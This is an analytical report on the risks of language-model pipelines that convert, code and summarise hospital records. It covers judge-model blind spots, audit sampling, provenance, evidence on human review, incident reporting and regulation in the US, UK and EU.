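A language model used to judge another model's output can miss errors if the two models are similar. Models with similar training may interpret an abbreviation in the same way, so a judge that also misreads "MS" as multiple sclerosis will approve the wrong code. In the VeriFact study, Chung and colleagues used the same Llama model to write the summaries, split them into statements and judge them. They did not test a different judge, so the study doesn't establish how many errors this hid.

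Bedi and colleagues set their checker so that no more than 15% of documents would contain a fabrication that it failed to flag. When they simulated labelling errors that matched the judge's mistakes, the share of documents with a missed fabrication rose from about 13% to 27% for one hospital's discharge summaries. Their own labels came from GPT-5 and their judge was GPT-5-mini, and they acknowledge that the two may make the same errors.

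A judge model from another company helps only with errors the two models don't share. Fox and colleagues repeated part of their test with a Gemini model, which scored at least 0.95 on added or altered content but between 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

Tests of a language model judge also need to include errors for it to find. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports perfect agreement between its judge and clinicians on fabrication, but both found none in any of the 30 outputs, so a judge that approved everything would have scored the same.

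### Watching code frequencies over time

A new model or prompt can cause jumps in recorded disease, which are also a warning sign if the hospital tracks its code totals. Marfoglia and colleagues recommend software that monitors for such changes, known as drift, but they don't test it.

Monitoring monthly diagnosis counts can miss a low rate of errors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 stays a year, or about 1,670 a month, including 330 patients with type 2 diabetes and 10 with type 1. The type 1 count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, the square root of its average. A common alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average, or about 20 patients. The model would have to record about 3% of the type 2 patients as type 1 to reach that threshold in a typical month.

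A 2% error rate would produce about seven extra type 1 patients a month, which could easily go unnoticed. Adding up the counts over three months would probably trigger the alarm, but by then about 20 patients would have the wrong code. An error that affects one patient a year would never show up in the counts.

Monitoring can also reveal omissions that are hard to find in individual records. If 30% of records normally contain an allergy and the share falls to 25% after an update, the model is probably dropping allergies. But the baseline has to predate the model, because if the model has dropped allergies since its first day, 25% will look normal. Seasonal illnesses and annual code changes also shift these rates, so staff have to read some of the records behind an alarm.

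### How many records an audit has to read

People can estimate the remaining error rate by checking a random sample of the records that passed every automated check. If a fraction p of records contains an error, the chance of finding none in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. An audit that finds no errors rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p, or p ≈ 3 ÷ n

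| Records checked, with no errors found | Highest rate still possible | Errors a year in 20,000 stays at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |

The 30 outputs in *MedCaseAgent* belong in the top row, so even if none contained a fabrication, the true rate could still be as high as one in ten. By the same formula, Bedi and colleagues need at least 19 documents to set their omission threshold, because their limit is 15% and 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05.

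Finding even one error in 3,000 records raises the highest plausible error rate to about 1 in 630. The formula also assumes that the reader notices every error. If readers notice 60% of errors, a clean audit of 3,000 records rules out only rates above 1 in 600. A new model or prompt requires a new audit, because the old sample came from software the hospital no longer uses.

Random audits are a poor way to find rare, severe errors. Suppose the pipeline loses a life-threatening penicillin allergy in one stay out of 20,000, or about one patient a year. A random audit of 3,000 records has a 14% chance of including that patient. Ruling out an error rate that high would take an audit of 60,000 records, or three years of hospital stays.

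A targeted audit can do much better. If 1,000 of the year's patients have a serious allergy in their notes, staff can check all 1,000 and would find the missing allergy if they read carefully. They have to find these patients by searching the original notes, because a search of the converted records would skip the patients whose allergies had disappeared.

### Finding and repairing records after a fault

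Once a hospital discovers a fault, it needs to know which entries the faulty software produced. FHIR has a resource called Provenance for this purpose. For the woman's false heart failure, it could hold the following:

| Part of the Provenance record | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | The heart failure entry, including its version |
| Recorded | The date and time |
| Agent | The conversion software and its version, and anyone who approved the entry |
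| Entity | The doctor's note that the software used as its source |
| Activity | What happened, such as the creation of the entry |

FHIR's widely used fourth release requires a Provenance record to include only the target, the time and one agent. The record can therefore be valid without identifying the source note, and it has no standard field for the prompt or the version of the lookup table.

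HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, is also working on guidance for labelling data that AI has produced. Its code system includes the label AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which software can attach to an entry to warn later readers. The guidance also describes how a Provenance record can identify the model and link to a description of it, which helps anyone who has to investigate the entry.

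No survey seems to have measured how often hospitals attach either one to machine-made entries. The core data set for certified EHR software in the US has long defined provenance as little more than the author's organisation and a time stamp, which don't show whether a doctor or a model wrote the entry. Provenance can also be lost in later conversions, for example when a research database leaves its source columns empty.

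Suppose the hospital discovers on 10 June that a model version installed on 1 March sometimes drops the "no" from "no heart failure". By then it has processed about 5,500 stays and 55,000 codes. If the provenance records are complete, a query can pick out the heart failure entries this version created, perhaps a few hundred. Otherwise, staff can't separate them from entries that doctors made or other software converted.

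The hospital can then mark the false entries as "entered in error", a status that FHIR provides, and send the correction to everyone who received them. Provenance doesn't record who received the entries. FHIR has a separate resource, AuditEvent, for logging when someone views or sends data, so a recall needs both resources.

Reprocessing means running the original notes through the corrected software, so the hospital must have kept those notes. The hospital should replace only the entries that the fault affected, because rerunning a language model may change others that were correct. Provenance records also show which entries clinicians have since edited, so that the software doesn't overwrite the edits.

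None of this would find the woman's missing allergy. A Provenance record describes an entry, and the software never created an entry for the allergy, so a search for the faulty version's entries would not reveal the omission. To repair omissions, the hospital needs a separate log of every note each version processed, including notes that produced no entries, so it can run them again.

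## Do human reviewers catch the rest, and does anyone learn of failures?

Hospitals that use language models on records usually promise that a person will check the output. One example is the AI discharge tool at Chelsea and Westminster, which the NHS plans to roll out nationally. According to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, received an assurance that human sign-off would be the final step.

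Human review is useful because omissions pass most automated checks. A doctor who treated the woman with pneumonia might remember her penicillin allergy and notice that the letter leaves it out. A doctor can also ask the patient or phone the ward.

Doctors who use AI scribes find errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed British GPs, about 140 of whom used a scribe. Of these, 32% came across errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. More than half still rated the scribe's notes better than their usual ones.

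The GPs could report only the errors they noticed. Measuring what reviewers miss takes drafts in which someone else has already found the errors.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial from October 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. Staff assembled the discharge documents for one group from standard templates. For the other, they worked from drafts by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with model drafts. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing.

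| Error in the model's draft | Found in the drafts | Corrected by reviewers | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the record did not support | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

Twenty of the 44 errors therefore remained after review, or about one for every three documents. With only 22 errors of each kind, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between them is too large to attribute to chance.

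Doctors probably notice invented statements more easily than wrongly expanded abbreviations because they were in the room and don't recognise what was invented. A wrong expansion appears where the right one would be, and it removes the abbreviation that might have prompted the doctor to check. If a model turns a heart clinic's "MS" into "multiple sclerosis", the reviewer sees an ordinary diagnosis spelled out in full. This is a particular problem for record pipelines, because much of normalisation consists of replacing shorthand with standard terms.

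Raters in the trial judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records seriously consequential, and families understood the discharge information equally well in both groups. But zero serious errors in 58 documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and the trial covered only one department treating children, who mostly have short medical histories.

Yesil also points out that the number of edits is a poor measure of safety, since these doctors edited most of the drafts and still missed most of the wrong expansions. Hospitals could instead keep each unedited draft and compare it with the signed version. This would show what reviewers changed, but someone would still have to read the notes to find what they overlooked.

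### Over-reliance on the draft

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, may explain why the residents at NYU Langone edited AI drafts less than human ones, even though the AI drafts had more errors.

Reviewers may leave many errors in place even when software highlights them. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians each review 25 machine-written summaries. In about half of the summaries, chosen at random, the software highlighted suspect sentences and possible omissions. With the highlights, the clinicians removed or rewrote only 56% of the fabricated sentences, even though the checker normally flags more than 80% of them. Editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the highlights. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and hardly used the highlights. Three reviewers are too few to support firm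 conclusions, and GPT-5 rather than a person scored the omissions in the edited summaries.

Review can also remove correct information. In a South Korean experiment reported in JUCM, six emergency physicians edited 300 draft discharge notes based on 50 cases. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, slightly lower than the unedited drafts, which scored 4.34. The doctors may have preferred shorter notes, but a program that later reads the edited notes gets fewer facts.

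### The evidence that review works

The same Korean experiment is also some of the best evidence in favour of review. The physicians wrote another 300 notes without help, and the edited notes beat these on every measure:

| Rating out of 5 | Written without help | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.17 |

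Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Participants in the Swedish and Norwegian coding trial also worked faster on longer notes, with no drop in accuracy. They had close to ideal conditions for review, with the note in front of them and only a few suggestions to consider.

So a trained person with a good interface can work faster with no measurable loss of accuracy, at least on short documents in an experiment. But study participants know that someone will grade their work, and neither experiment was large enough to show whether they missed rare, dangerous errors.

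The source of the saved time also matters. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, or about 130 words in 32 seconds. That is enough time for a doctor to read a short note and change a phrase, but not to go back through the patient's record. An emergency physician who has just examined the patient may not need to check the record, but a coder or records clerk who never met the patient does.

Time savings can disappear when reviewers read more slowly. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which eight eye doctors edited model drafts for simulated patients and nine wrote the same documents from templates. The editors finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner on average, but the uncertainty ranged from two and a half minutes sooner to half a minute later. They took longer than the template group on referral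 letters. In the Taiwanese coding trial, by contrast, coders sped up even when the suggestions were poor, so a hospital that sees a large time saving should find out how much checking its reviewers did.

Vendors tend to favour training as the answer. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a GP and the clinical safety officer at the scribe company Heidi, argues that the missing safeguard is teaching clinicians to read the output critically, rather than regulation. Training is cheap and probably helps. But Heidi, whose product most scribe users in the GP survey used, benefits from an argument that leaves the safeguard to its customers. Hospitals would also struggle to tell whether the training had worked. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) found no validated test of whether clinicians can judge AI output.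 The emergency department trial suggests a simple one, planting wrong abbreviations in practice drafts and counting how many each reviewer finds.

### Steps that nobody reviews

In all of these experiments, a reviewer received a whole document written for people to read. Much of a pipeline's output is nothing like that:

| Step | Who might check it | What that person has to compare |
|---|---|---|
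| Writing conversion rules in advance | Data engineers and clinicians, once | The source field and the proposed target |
| Converting each note to FHIR | Usually nobody | Nothing |
| Condensing a long record before summarising it | Usually nobody | Nothing |
| Suggesting billing codes | A coder | The suggested codes and the notes |
| "Touchless" coding | Nobody before the claim goes out | Nothing |
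| Drafting a discharge letter | The discharging doctor | The draft, with the chart open in another window |
| Loading a research database | A researcher, months later | The standard code and sometimes the original one |

Volume explains much of this. If a hospital has 20,000 stays a year and each produces 200 FHIR entries, checking all 4 million entries at only ten seconds each would take about 11,000 hours, or seven people working full-time. A hospital that bought the software to save labour is unlikely to hire them. Checking ten billing codes per stay at the same speed would take about 560 hours, which one part-time coder could manage.

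Any reviewers hired would probably get worse at catching errors over time. At 97% accuracy, a reviewer sees about 32 correct entries for each wrong one, and so comes to expect that the next entry will be correct. More accurate software makes this worse, because errors become rarer and reviewers expect them even less.

Later readers are even less able to catch errors. The family doctor who receives a converted diagnosis has no hospital notes to compare it with. Even the clinician whose name is on a note may not be much help a few weeks later. The University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute describes research on scribes in which clinicians reported not recognising their own notes at the patient's next visit.

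### What patients notice

Patients are sometimes the last check, and they catch some errors that clinicians miss. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes several accounts from patients who did so. In one, a summary gave the wrong diagnosis. The patient, a healthcare professional, noticed the error and eventually got it corrected, after staff had described it as a typo.

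Stanciuc gives more examples from the same findings. A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. Another wrote that a doctor had told a patient to stay on Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Software would probably have missed that omission, but the patient remembered the instruction.

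The accounts can't show how common such errors are, because patients volunteered them and there were only 44, including complaints about consent and privacy. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes. Records written by people also contain errors. *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*, in Pharmacy Business, covers an earlier survey for the same watchdog, in which the errors included missing diagnoses, treatments and medicines.

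Patients also need to know that there are AI notes to check. In an April 2026 poll of 4,039 adults, 2,795 had had an appointment in the past year, and nearly 90% of those were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of them probably had appointments without a scribe, but nobody knows how many. The people most affected by errors may also be those who have trouble challenging them. One patient with a communication disability found that the AI notes in the NHS app didn't match what the patient had meant to say.

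None of this helps with the steps patients don't see. A patient who reads "type 1 diabetes" in a letter can object to it, but she will never see the code for it, 46635009, in a message between two computers, and a row in a research database doesn't usually carry her name. *The NHS's digital blind spot*, by Grimes and Oskrochi, describes an older failure of this kind that didn't involve a language model. Code-mapping errors in QRisk2, a calculator for the risk of heart attack and stroke, affected up to 270,000 people. A patient with a wrong score would have seen a percentage at most, with nothing to compare it against.

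### Who knows that a model is running?

A reviewer can only be wary of a model's output if somebody knows that a model produced it. An inventory can list every AI system in the hospital with its version, its task and the person responsible for it, but a complete one is hard to maintain. An inventory built from purchase orders would miss the automated coding that Oracle Health added to a record system hospitals already had. A list of the hospital's own software would miss a coding model run by an outside billing company. A hospital's inventory could also leave out mapping and normalisation, as the national survey did.

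An inventory also goes out of date whenever a vendor changes the model or the prompt. Contracts can require vendors to give notice before each change and allow time for the hospital to test the new version on its own records. The notice has to come first because an update can make results worse, as happened when the newer Claude Opus version coded worse than its predecessor.

In England, two NHS standards are meant to force some of this work. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage the clinical risks of their software, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that deploy it. Grimes and Oskrochi argue that compliance is weak. They write that many clinicians learned of their obligations only when NHS England sent out a letter about scribes, and that some suppliers treat the safety documents as an afterthought. GP practices and care providers also lack the IT and governance staff that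 hospitals have. Both work for a company that sells compliance services, and they describe problems seen in their own work without measuring how common they are.

The available figures come from the scribe market, where buyers can at least see what they are buying. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* examined 121 products:

| What buyers could find | Products |
|---|---|
| A data-protection statement, though rarely with evidence behind it | 88 (73%) |
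| Access only by contacting the vendor or booking a demonstration | 51 (42%) |
| Clear availability in the UK or the NHS | 46 (38%) |

It concluded that clinicians may struggle to tell which products are registered medical devices or meet the NHS safety standards. NHS England has since published a registry, which opened with 19 self-certified suppliers, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). According to Stanciuc, 27 different scribes were in use by the end of August. The registry may have grown by then, so these numbers don't prove that anyone is using an unlisted product. But self-certification gives a buyer only the supplier's own judgment, and a registry of scribe suppliers doesn't cover conversion engines inside data exchanges.

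### Where failures get reported

Staff may notice a fault and not report it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the record system of a European university hospital and used mostly for summaries, searches and drafting notes. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months. Feedback fell compared with the pilot. Yuksel suggests that people stop reporting once a tool becomes routine. The pilot physicians were probably also keener and more aware of being in a test. Either way, a hospital learns very little about an established tool's accuracy from getting few complaints.

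National reporting systems have a different weakness in that they depend on someone suspecting the software. In England, NHS staff can report patient-safety incidents to a national service, and faults in medical devices go to the regulator, the MHRA. Unless an entry is labelled as software-generated, a doctor who sees a wrong diagnosis in a referral has no reason to suspect software and will record it as a clerical mistake or correct it. Software that converts or codes records may also not count as a medical device, in which case the device system is the wrong place to report it.

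The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) calls for national reporting of clinical risks that digital systems cause, and for the NHS to use the results when deciding what to buy. It also recommends that hospitals share incident findings with one another and with suppliers, and that investigators examine the part software played in each incident. These recommendations suggest that the college's members don't see this happening reliably now.

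In the US, ECRI, a non-profit that collects and analyses safety reports from healthcare providers, extended its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Pooling reports matters a lot for this kind of fault. If forty hospitals use the same product and each sees one patient with an odd diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, the pattern shows only when their reports are combined. The network still depends on someone at each hospital noticing the case and identifying the right cause, so it will probably receive reports of only a small fraction of silent conversion errors.

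Outside testing can reveal failures before a patient is harmed or files a complaint. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) covers a report by Ontario's auditor general, who reviewed tests of AI scribes on two simulated consultations. The scribes, all recommended by the provincial government, regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information. Two conversations were enough to reveal the problem. A similar test of a conversion pipeline would need a few dozen invented records and someone to read the output.

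### Who answers for a shared fault?

Suppose the update that drops the "no" from "no heart failure" comes from a vendor, the hospital installs it, a regional data exchange passes the entry on, and a clinic changes a patient's medicines because of it. Each of the four holds part of what an investigator would need:

| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, the prompt and the timing of updates | What recipients did with the entry |
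| Hospital | Whether to use the tool, and who reviews its output | Changes inside the vendor's product |
| Data exchange | Where records go, and the log of deliveries | The original notes |
| Clinic | The treatment decision | Which software wrote the entry, unless a label came with it |

Each also has a plausible defence. The vendor can say that it told the hospital to review the output, and the hospital can say that nobody warned it about the update. The exchange delivered the entry unchanged, and the clinic trusted a diagnosis from a hospital. Courts can apportion damages afterwards, under rules that differ between countries. Healthwatch England wants roles and liability for mistakes made clear beforehand, as does the Royal College of Physicians, which asks for clear accountability.

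Deciding who sends the corrections is more urgent for patients whose records are wrong. Contracts could assign that work in advance by requiring the vendor to report a known fault within a fixed number of days, the hospital to identify the affected entries, the exchange to supply the list of recipients, and each recipient to confirm the repair. Without such terms, the exchange may have no duty to search its logs, and the hospital may not know which clinics to call.

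People tend to blame whoever last handled the record. In the London diabetes case reported by Fortune (2025), the NHS representative attributed the error to a slip by the person who saved the wrong version. It is still unknown why the tool produced the false entry.

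## Which laws cover software that transforms records?

A vendor whose software update changes "no heart failure" to "heart failure" may never have had to show a regulator that the software works. In the US, the UK and the EU, device regulators can demand evidence of safety only if a product counts as a medical device. That depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends the software to do, and record conversion is a borderline case under all three definitions.

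The laws that apply can also differ between the four jobs, so it helps to treat them as four products: a mapper, a normaliser, a billing coder and a summariser for discharge letters.

### What American device law leaves out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which federal law defines broadly as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition by adding section 520(o)(1) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It excludes five kinds of software function. One covers healthy-lifestyle apps and has no bearing on records. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Classification Regulations* (2021) sets out the other four:

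| Exemption | Software functions it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Billing, claims, scheduling, information about patient populations | The software supports the running of a health care facility |
| Patient records | Transferring, storing, converting or displaying the equivalent of a paper chart | Health professionals created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records; the records are part of certified software; the function does not interpret them for diagnosis or treatment |
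| Test and device data | Transferring, storing, converting or displaying laboratory results and device readings | The function does not interpret or analyse the data |
| Decision support | Displaying or analysing medical information and supporting recommendations to a professional | The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation; the function does not analyse images or signals |

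The FDA judges each function separately. A product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions, and the analysis can be a device even though the storage is not.

The coder is the easiest case because billing and claims fall under the administration exemption, regardless of how accurate the codes are. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the hospital also copies the codes into the patient's problem list, where doctors consult them. But the exemption depends on intended purpose, so a vendor that sells its coder only for billing is probably still exempt.

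Congress let the FDA regulate some exempt functions if the agency finds that they are reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA's documents differ on which functions this covers. *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) includes administrative software. The 2021 rule lists only records, test data and decision support, which matches the wording of the Act. The FDA therefore probably can't use this power to regulate software that assigns billing codes.

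### Does a language model only "convert formats"?

The mapper and the normaliser depend on the exemptions for records and test data. The records exemption excludes software that interprets the data only if the purpose is diagnosis, treatment or something similar, while the test-data exemption excludes software that interprets or analyses the data for any purpose. The same model could therefore be exempt when it converts a doctor's note and regulated when it converts a laboratory feed.

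A record might contain the line "Glucose 219" with no unit. Software that adds mg/dL under a fixed rule, because the laboratory always reports in mg/dL, is following a specification. A model that adds mg/dL because 219 mmol/L would be implausibly high has arguably interpreted the result, even though its answer is correct.

The FDA's older texts support a strict reading. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011) created a category for software and hardware that pass along medical device data. It covered conversion "according to preset specifications" and excluded any system that modified the data. The agency deleted "exchange" from its draft because the word might suggest an active role in generating or manipulating data. FDA's *Medical Device Data Systems*, an overview page, still describes these systems as leaving the data unmodified. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*,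 an online questionnaire for developers, limits the exemption to software intended solely to transfer, store, convert or display data.

On this reading, a language model that converts each record does more than apply a preset specification. If it marks the diabetes in "New dx T2DM, start metformin" as active, it adds a status that the doctor didn't write. If it expands "MS" to mitral stenosis rather than multiple sclerosis, no preset specification determines that choice, and a second run might produce a different result.

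There is also a reasonable argument for exemption. Congress wrote "convert formats" into the Act five years after the 2011 rule and did not include the rule's word "preset". The Act classifies software by purpose, and a mapper's purpose is to move a record, while the doctor still makes the diagnosis. Fixed tables also change meaning, for example by merging openEHR's heart failure classes IIIa and IIIb into one OMOP concept, and they are not generally considered medical devices. A lawyer could even argue that a FHIR profile is a preset specification, since it fixes the form of the output before the model starts.

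The FDA apparently thinks Congress kept the "preset" condition, because its 2019 guidance repeats the condition when describing which data systems the Act exempts. That guidance is not binding, though, and the passage concerns device data. The exemption seems more likely than not to hold for clinical notes, but doubtful for laboratory results with missing units or unclear names.

A mapper used only at design time raises much less legal concern. People approve its conversion rules before any patient's data passes through, so the specification is preset in the sense of the 2011 rule.

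The FDA does not seem to have published a decision settling whether a language model that converts records is a device. The agency is still gathering views on generative AI more broadly, and published a discussion paper on it in August (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

### Summaries as decision support

It is hard to argue that a summariser only converts records, since it also leaves some of their content out. There is a stronger case for the decision-support exemption, which requires that a health professional can check the basis for what the software presents and need not rely mainly on it. A summariser that links each statement to a source note has a fair chance of meeting that condition, because without links a doctor can check little short of rereading the chart.

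The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The previous version treated software as a device if it gave clinicians a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

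A background converter that fell outside the records exemption would have trouble qualifying for this one, which is written for a professional who sees the output and can check the basis for it. Usually nobody looks at a FHIR entry when the software creates it.

### The exemption that depends on certification

The records exemption applies only if the records are part of software certified under a programme run by ONC, the government's health IT office. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that certification is voluntary, but that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

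A converter inside a certified EHR can meet the certification condition, but a separate engine run by a data exchange may not. Products that lack only certification are not exempt, but in its 2019 guidance the FDA said it does not intend "at this time" to enforce device rules against them. The agency could change that policy without Congress, so a vendor of uncertified conversion software has a weaker legal position than larger competitors with certified products.

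Certification also used to be the main way hospitals learned about AI in their record systems. ONC (2024) introduced requirements for "decision support interventions" in its HTI-1 rule. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's removal, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and what its known limits are. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

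The disclosure duty applied only to certified health IT, not to healthcare software in general, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that, within a certified product, the duty covered only tools that the developer supplied. A hospital that bought its coding software from a separate company got no such disclosure.

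HTI-1 may never have covered software that converts records in the background. It defines a predictive tool as technology that supports decision-making with a model trained on data, and that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The obvious examples of decision support are sepsis alerts and readmission scores, which a user sees and acts on. A converter that picks a SNOMED CT code during a data transfer certainly classifies, but it supports a decision only in the remote sense that someone may later rely on the code. A summariser built into the record fits the definition much better. ONC doesn't seem to have published a decision about a converter, and a developer could reasonably have concluded that its converter was outside the rule.

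In early December 2026 the disclosure duties are still law, but they end in about three weeks, when ONC's next rule, HTI-5, takes effect. ONC proposed the rule in January 2026, and it is now final. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its effective date as 28 December, with a few parts following on 1 January 2027.

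*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of predictive tools under ONC's certification programme. ONC kept this cut to AI disclosure but dropped many of the other cuts it had proposed. It had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but in the end it removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged.

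HTI-5 keeps the certification programme, on which the records exemption from device law depends. Buyers will learn less from certification than before, however, because a record system can keep its certificate, and with it the exemption, without its developer disclosing anything about the models inside.

Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC dropped the duties partly because it considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But the FDA cannot regulate a record function that meets the Act's conditions, one of which is ONC certification, unless it makes a formal finding of serious risk. ONC's reasoning therefore works for a sepsis alert that counts as a device, but for an exempt mapper it relies on an agency that has no authority over the product without such a finding.

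### Device classes and safety standards in the UK

British device law divides products into classes by risk. For Class I, the lowest, the manufacturer declares that its product complies and registers it with the regulator, the MHRA. For Class IIa, an independent approved body must first assess the manufacturer. Standalone software generally belongs in Class I unless the manufacturer intends it for direct diagnosis or for monitoring vital functions.

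The discharge-summary tool piloted at Chelsea and Westminster is registered as a Class I medical device. Its makers must therefore meet obligations such as keeping technical documentation and reporting serious incidents, but registration does not mean that anyone outside the company has measured how often the tool leaves out a diagnosis.

In its 2025 guidance on tools that turn consultations into notes, NHS England says that using generative AI for summarising is likely to make a product a medical device, and it expects at least Class I registration. By analogy, any summariser used in the NHS should probably have that registration too. A mapper or normaliser that only moves records between systems probably isn't a medical device in the UK, but this is less clear if the model has to infer what a note means.

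The NHS clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, apply to health IT used in care whether or not it is a medical device. The manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the software must each appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log. For a mapper, the hazards would include a dropped negation or a swapped unit. These standards are the closest thing in any of the three jurisdictions to a current safety rule for plain conversion software, although compliance appears to be patchy.

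The British government has said for several years that it intends to move some software into higher classes. If it does, more summarisers will need an outside assessment, but mappers that aren't devices won't be affected.

### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses the same basic test of intended medical purpose. Its official guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, excludes programs that only store, archive, communicate or search for data. Under the guidance, software that changes how data is represented for a medical purpose can be a device, but a change made for compatibility does not readily make it one. This is more favorable to mapper vendors than anything the FDA has written, because mappers exist to make data compatible. However, the guidance is based on the assumption that the change leaves the medical content alone, and a language model may get that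 content wrong.

Software that qualifies as a medical device often falls into a higher class in the EU than in Britain. Under Rule 11 of the EU regulation, software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and the class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An outside organisation called a notified body then has to assess it. A summariser marketed as a typing aid might not fall under Rule 11, but one marketed to help the next doctor choose treatment would. A tool that a British company can register without outside assessment could therefore need one in Germany. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would put more software in lower classes.

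Device class also determines much of what happens under the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. These include risk management, logging, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

- **As a regulated product.** AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment. A Class IIa summariser is high-risk, and a Class I product is not.
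- **By use.** A separate list in the Act names high-risk uses. The health-related ones include emergency triage, decisions by public authorities on eligibility for health services, and pricing of health insurance. Converting, coding and summarising records do not appear on it.

Even for listed uses, the Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, as long as they don't profile people. Its introductory text gives the example of AI that turns unstructured data into structured data, which fairly describes a mapper reading clinical notes. The lawmakers evidently thought of this work as clerical, as it is in many offices, but in a hospital an error in the structured version can change a patient's treatment.

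The EU AI Act's original deadlines for high-risk systems were August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Record systems in the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation, a newer EU law in force since March 2025, covers record systems directly. Its definition of an EHR system includes systems that convert certain kinds of health data, as well as those that store, import or display it, if the manufacturer intends them for use in patient care or by patients. A mapper that feeds a clinic's records can therefore fall within the law even if it isn't a medical device.

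EHR systems will need two standard components, one that lets the system exchange data in a common European format and one that logs access, including who viewed which kind of data and where the data came from. The manufacturer tests the components and declares conformity itself. The rules apply from March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 2031 for laboratory results, images and discharge reports.

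These rules cover the exchange of records and mostly don't address whether the content is right. A system can satisfy the format requirement even if the converted record contains the code for type 1 diabetes and the patient has type 2. The log will help investigators afterwards because it records the source of the data, but it doesn't have to record that a language model chose the code.

### The four products compared

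Regulators have published few decisions on products like these, so most entries in this table give the most likely reading of the rules, not an official classification. The entries apply to products in which a model processes each record.

| Regime | Mapper | Normaliser | Coder | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Probably exempt for notes; doubtful for laboratory data | Probably exempt for diagnoses; doubtful for laboratory data | Exempt if intended for billing | Unsettled; best claim is decision support |
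| US disclosure duties (until 28 December 2026) | Probably outside | Probably outside | Arguable if built into certified software | Probably covered if built into certified software |
| UK device law | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Not a device if intended for payment or statistics | Class I, or IIa if intended for direct diagnosis |
| NHS safety standards | Apply | Apply | Apply if the codes are used in care | Apply |
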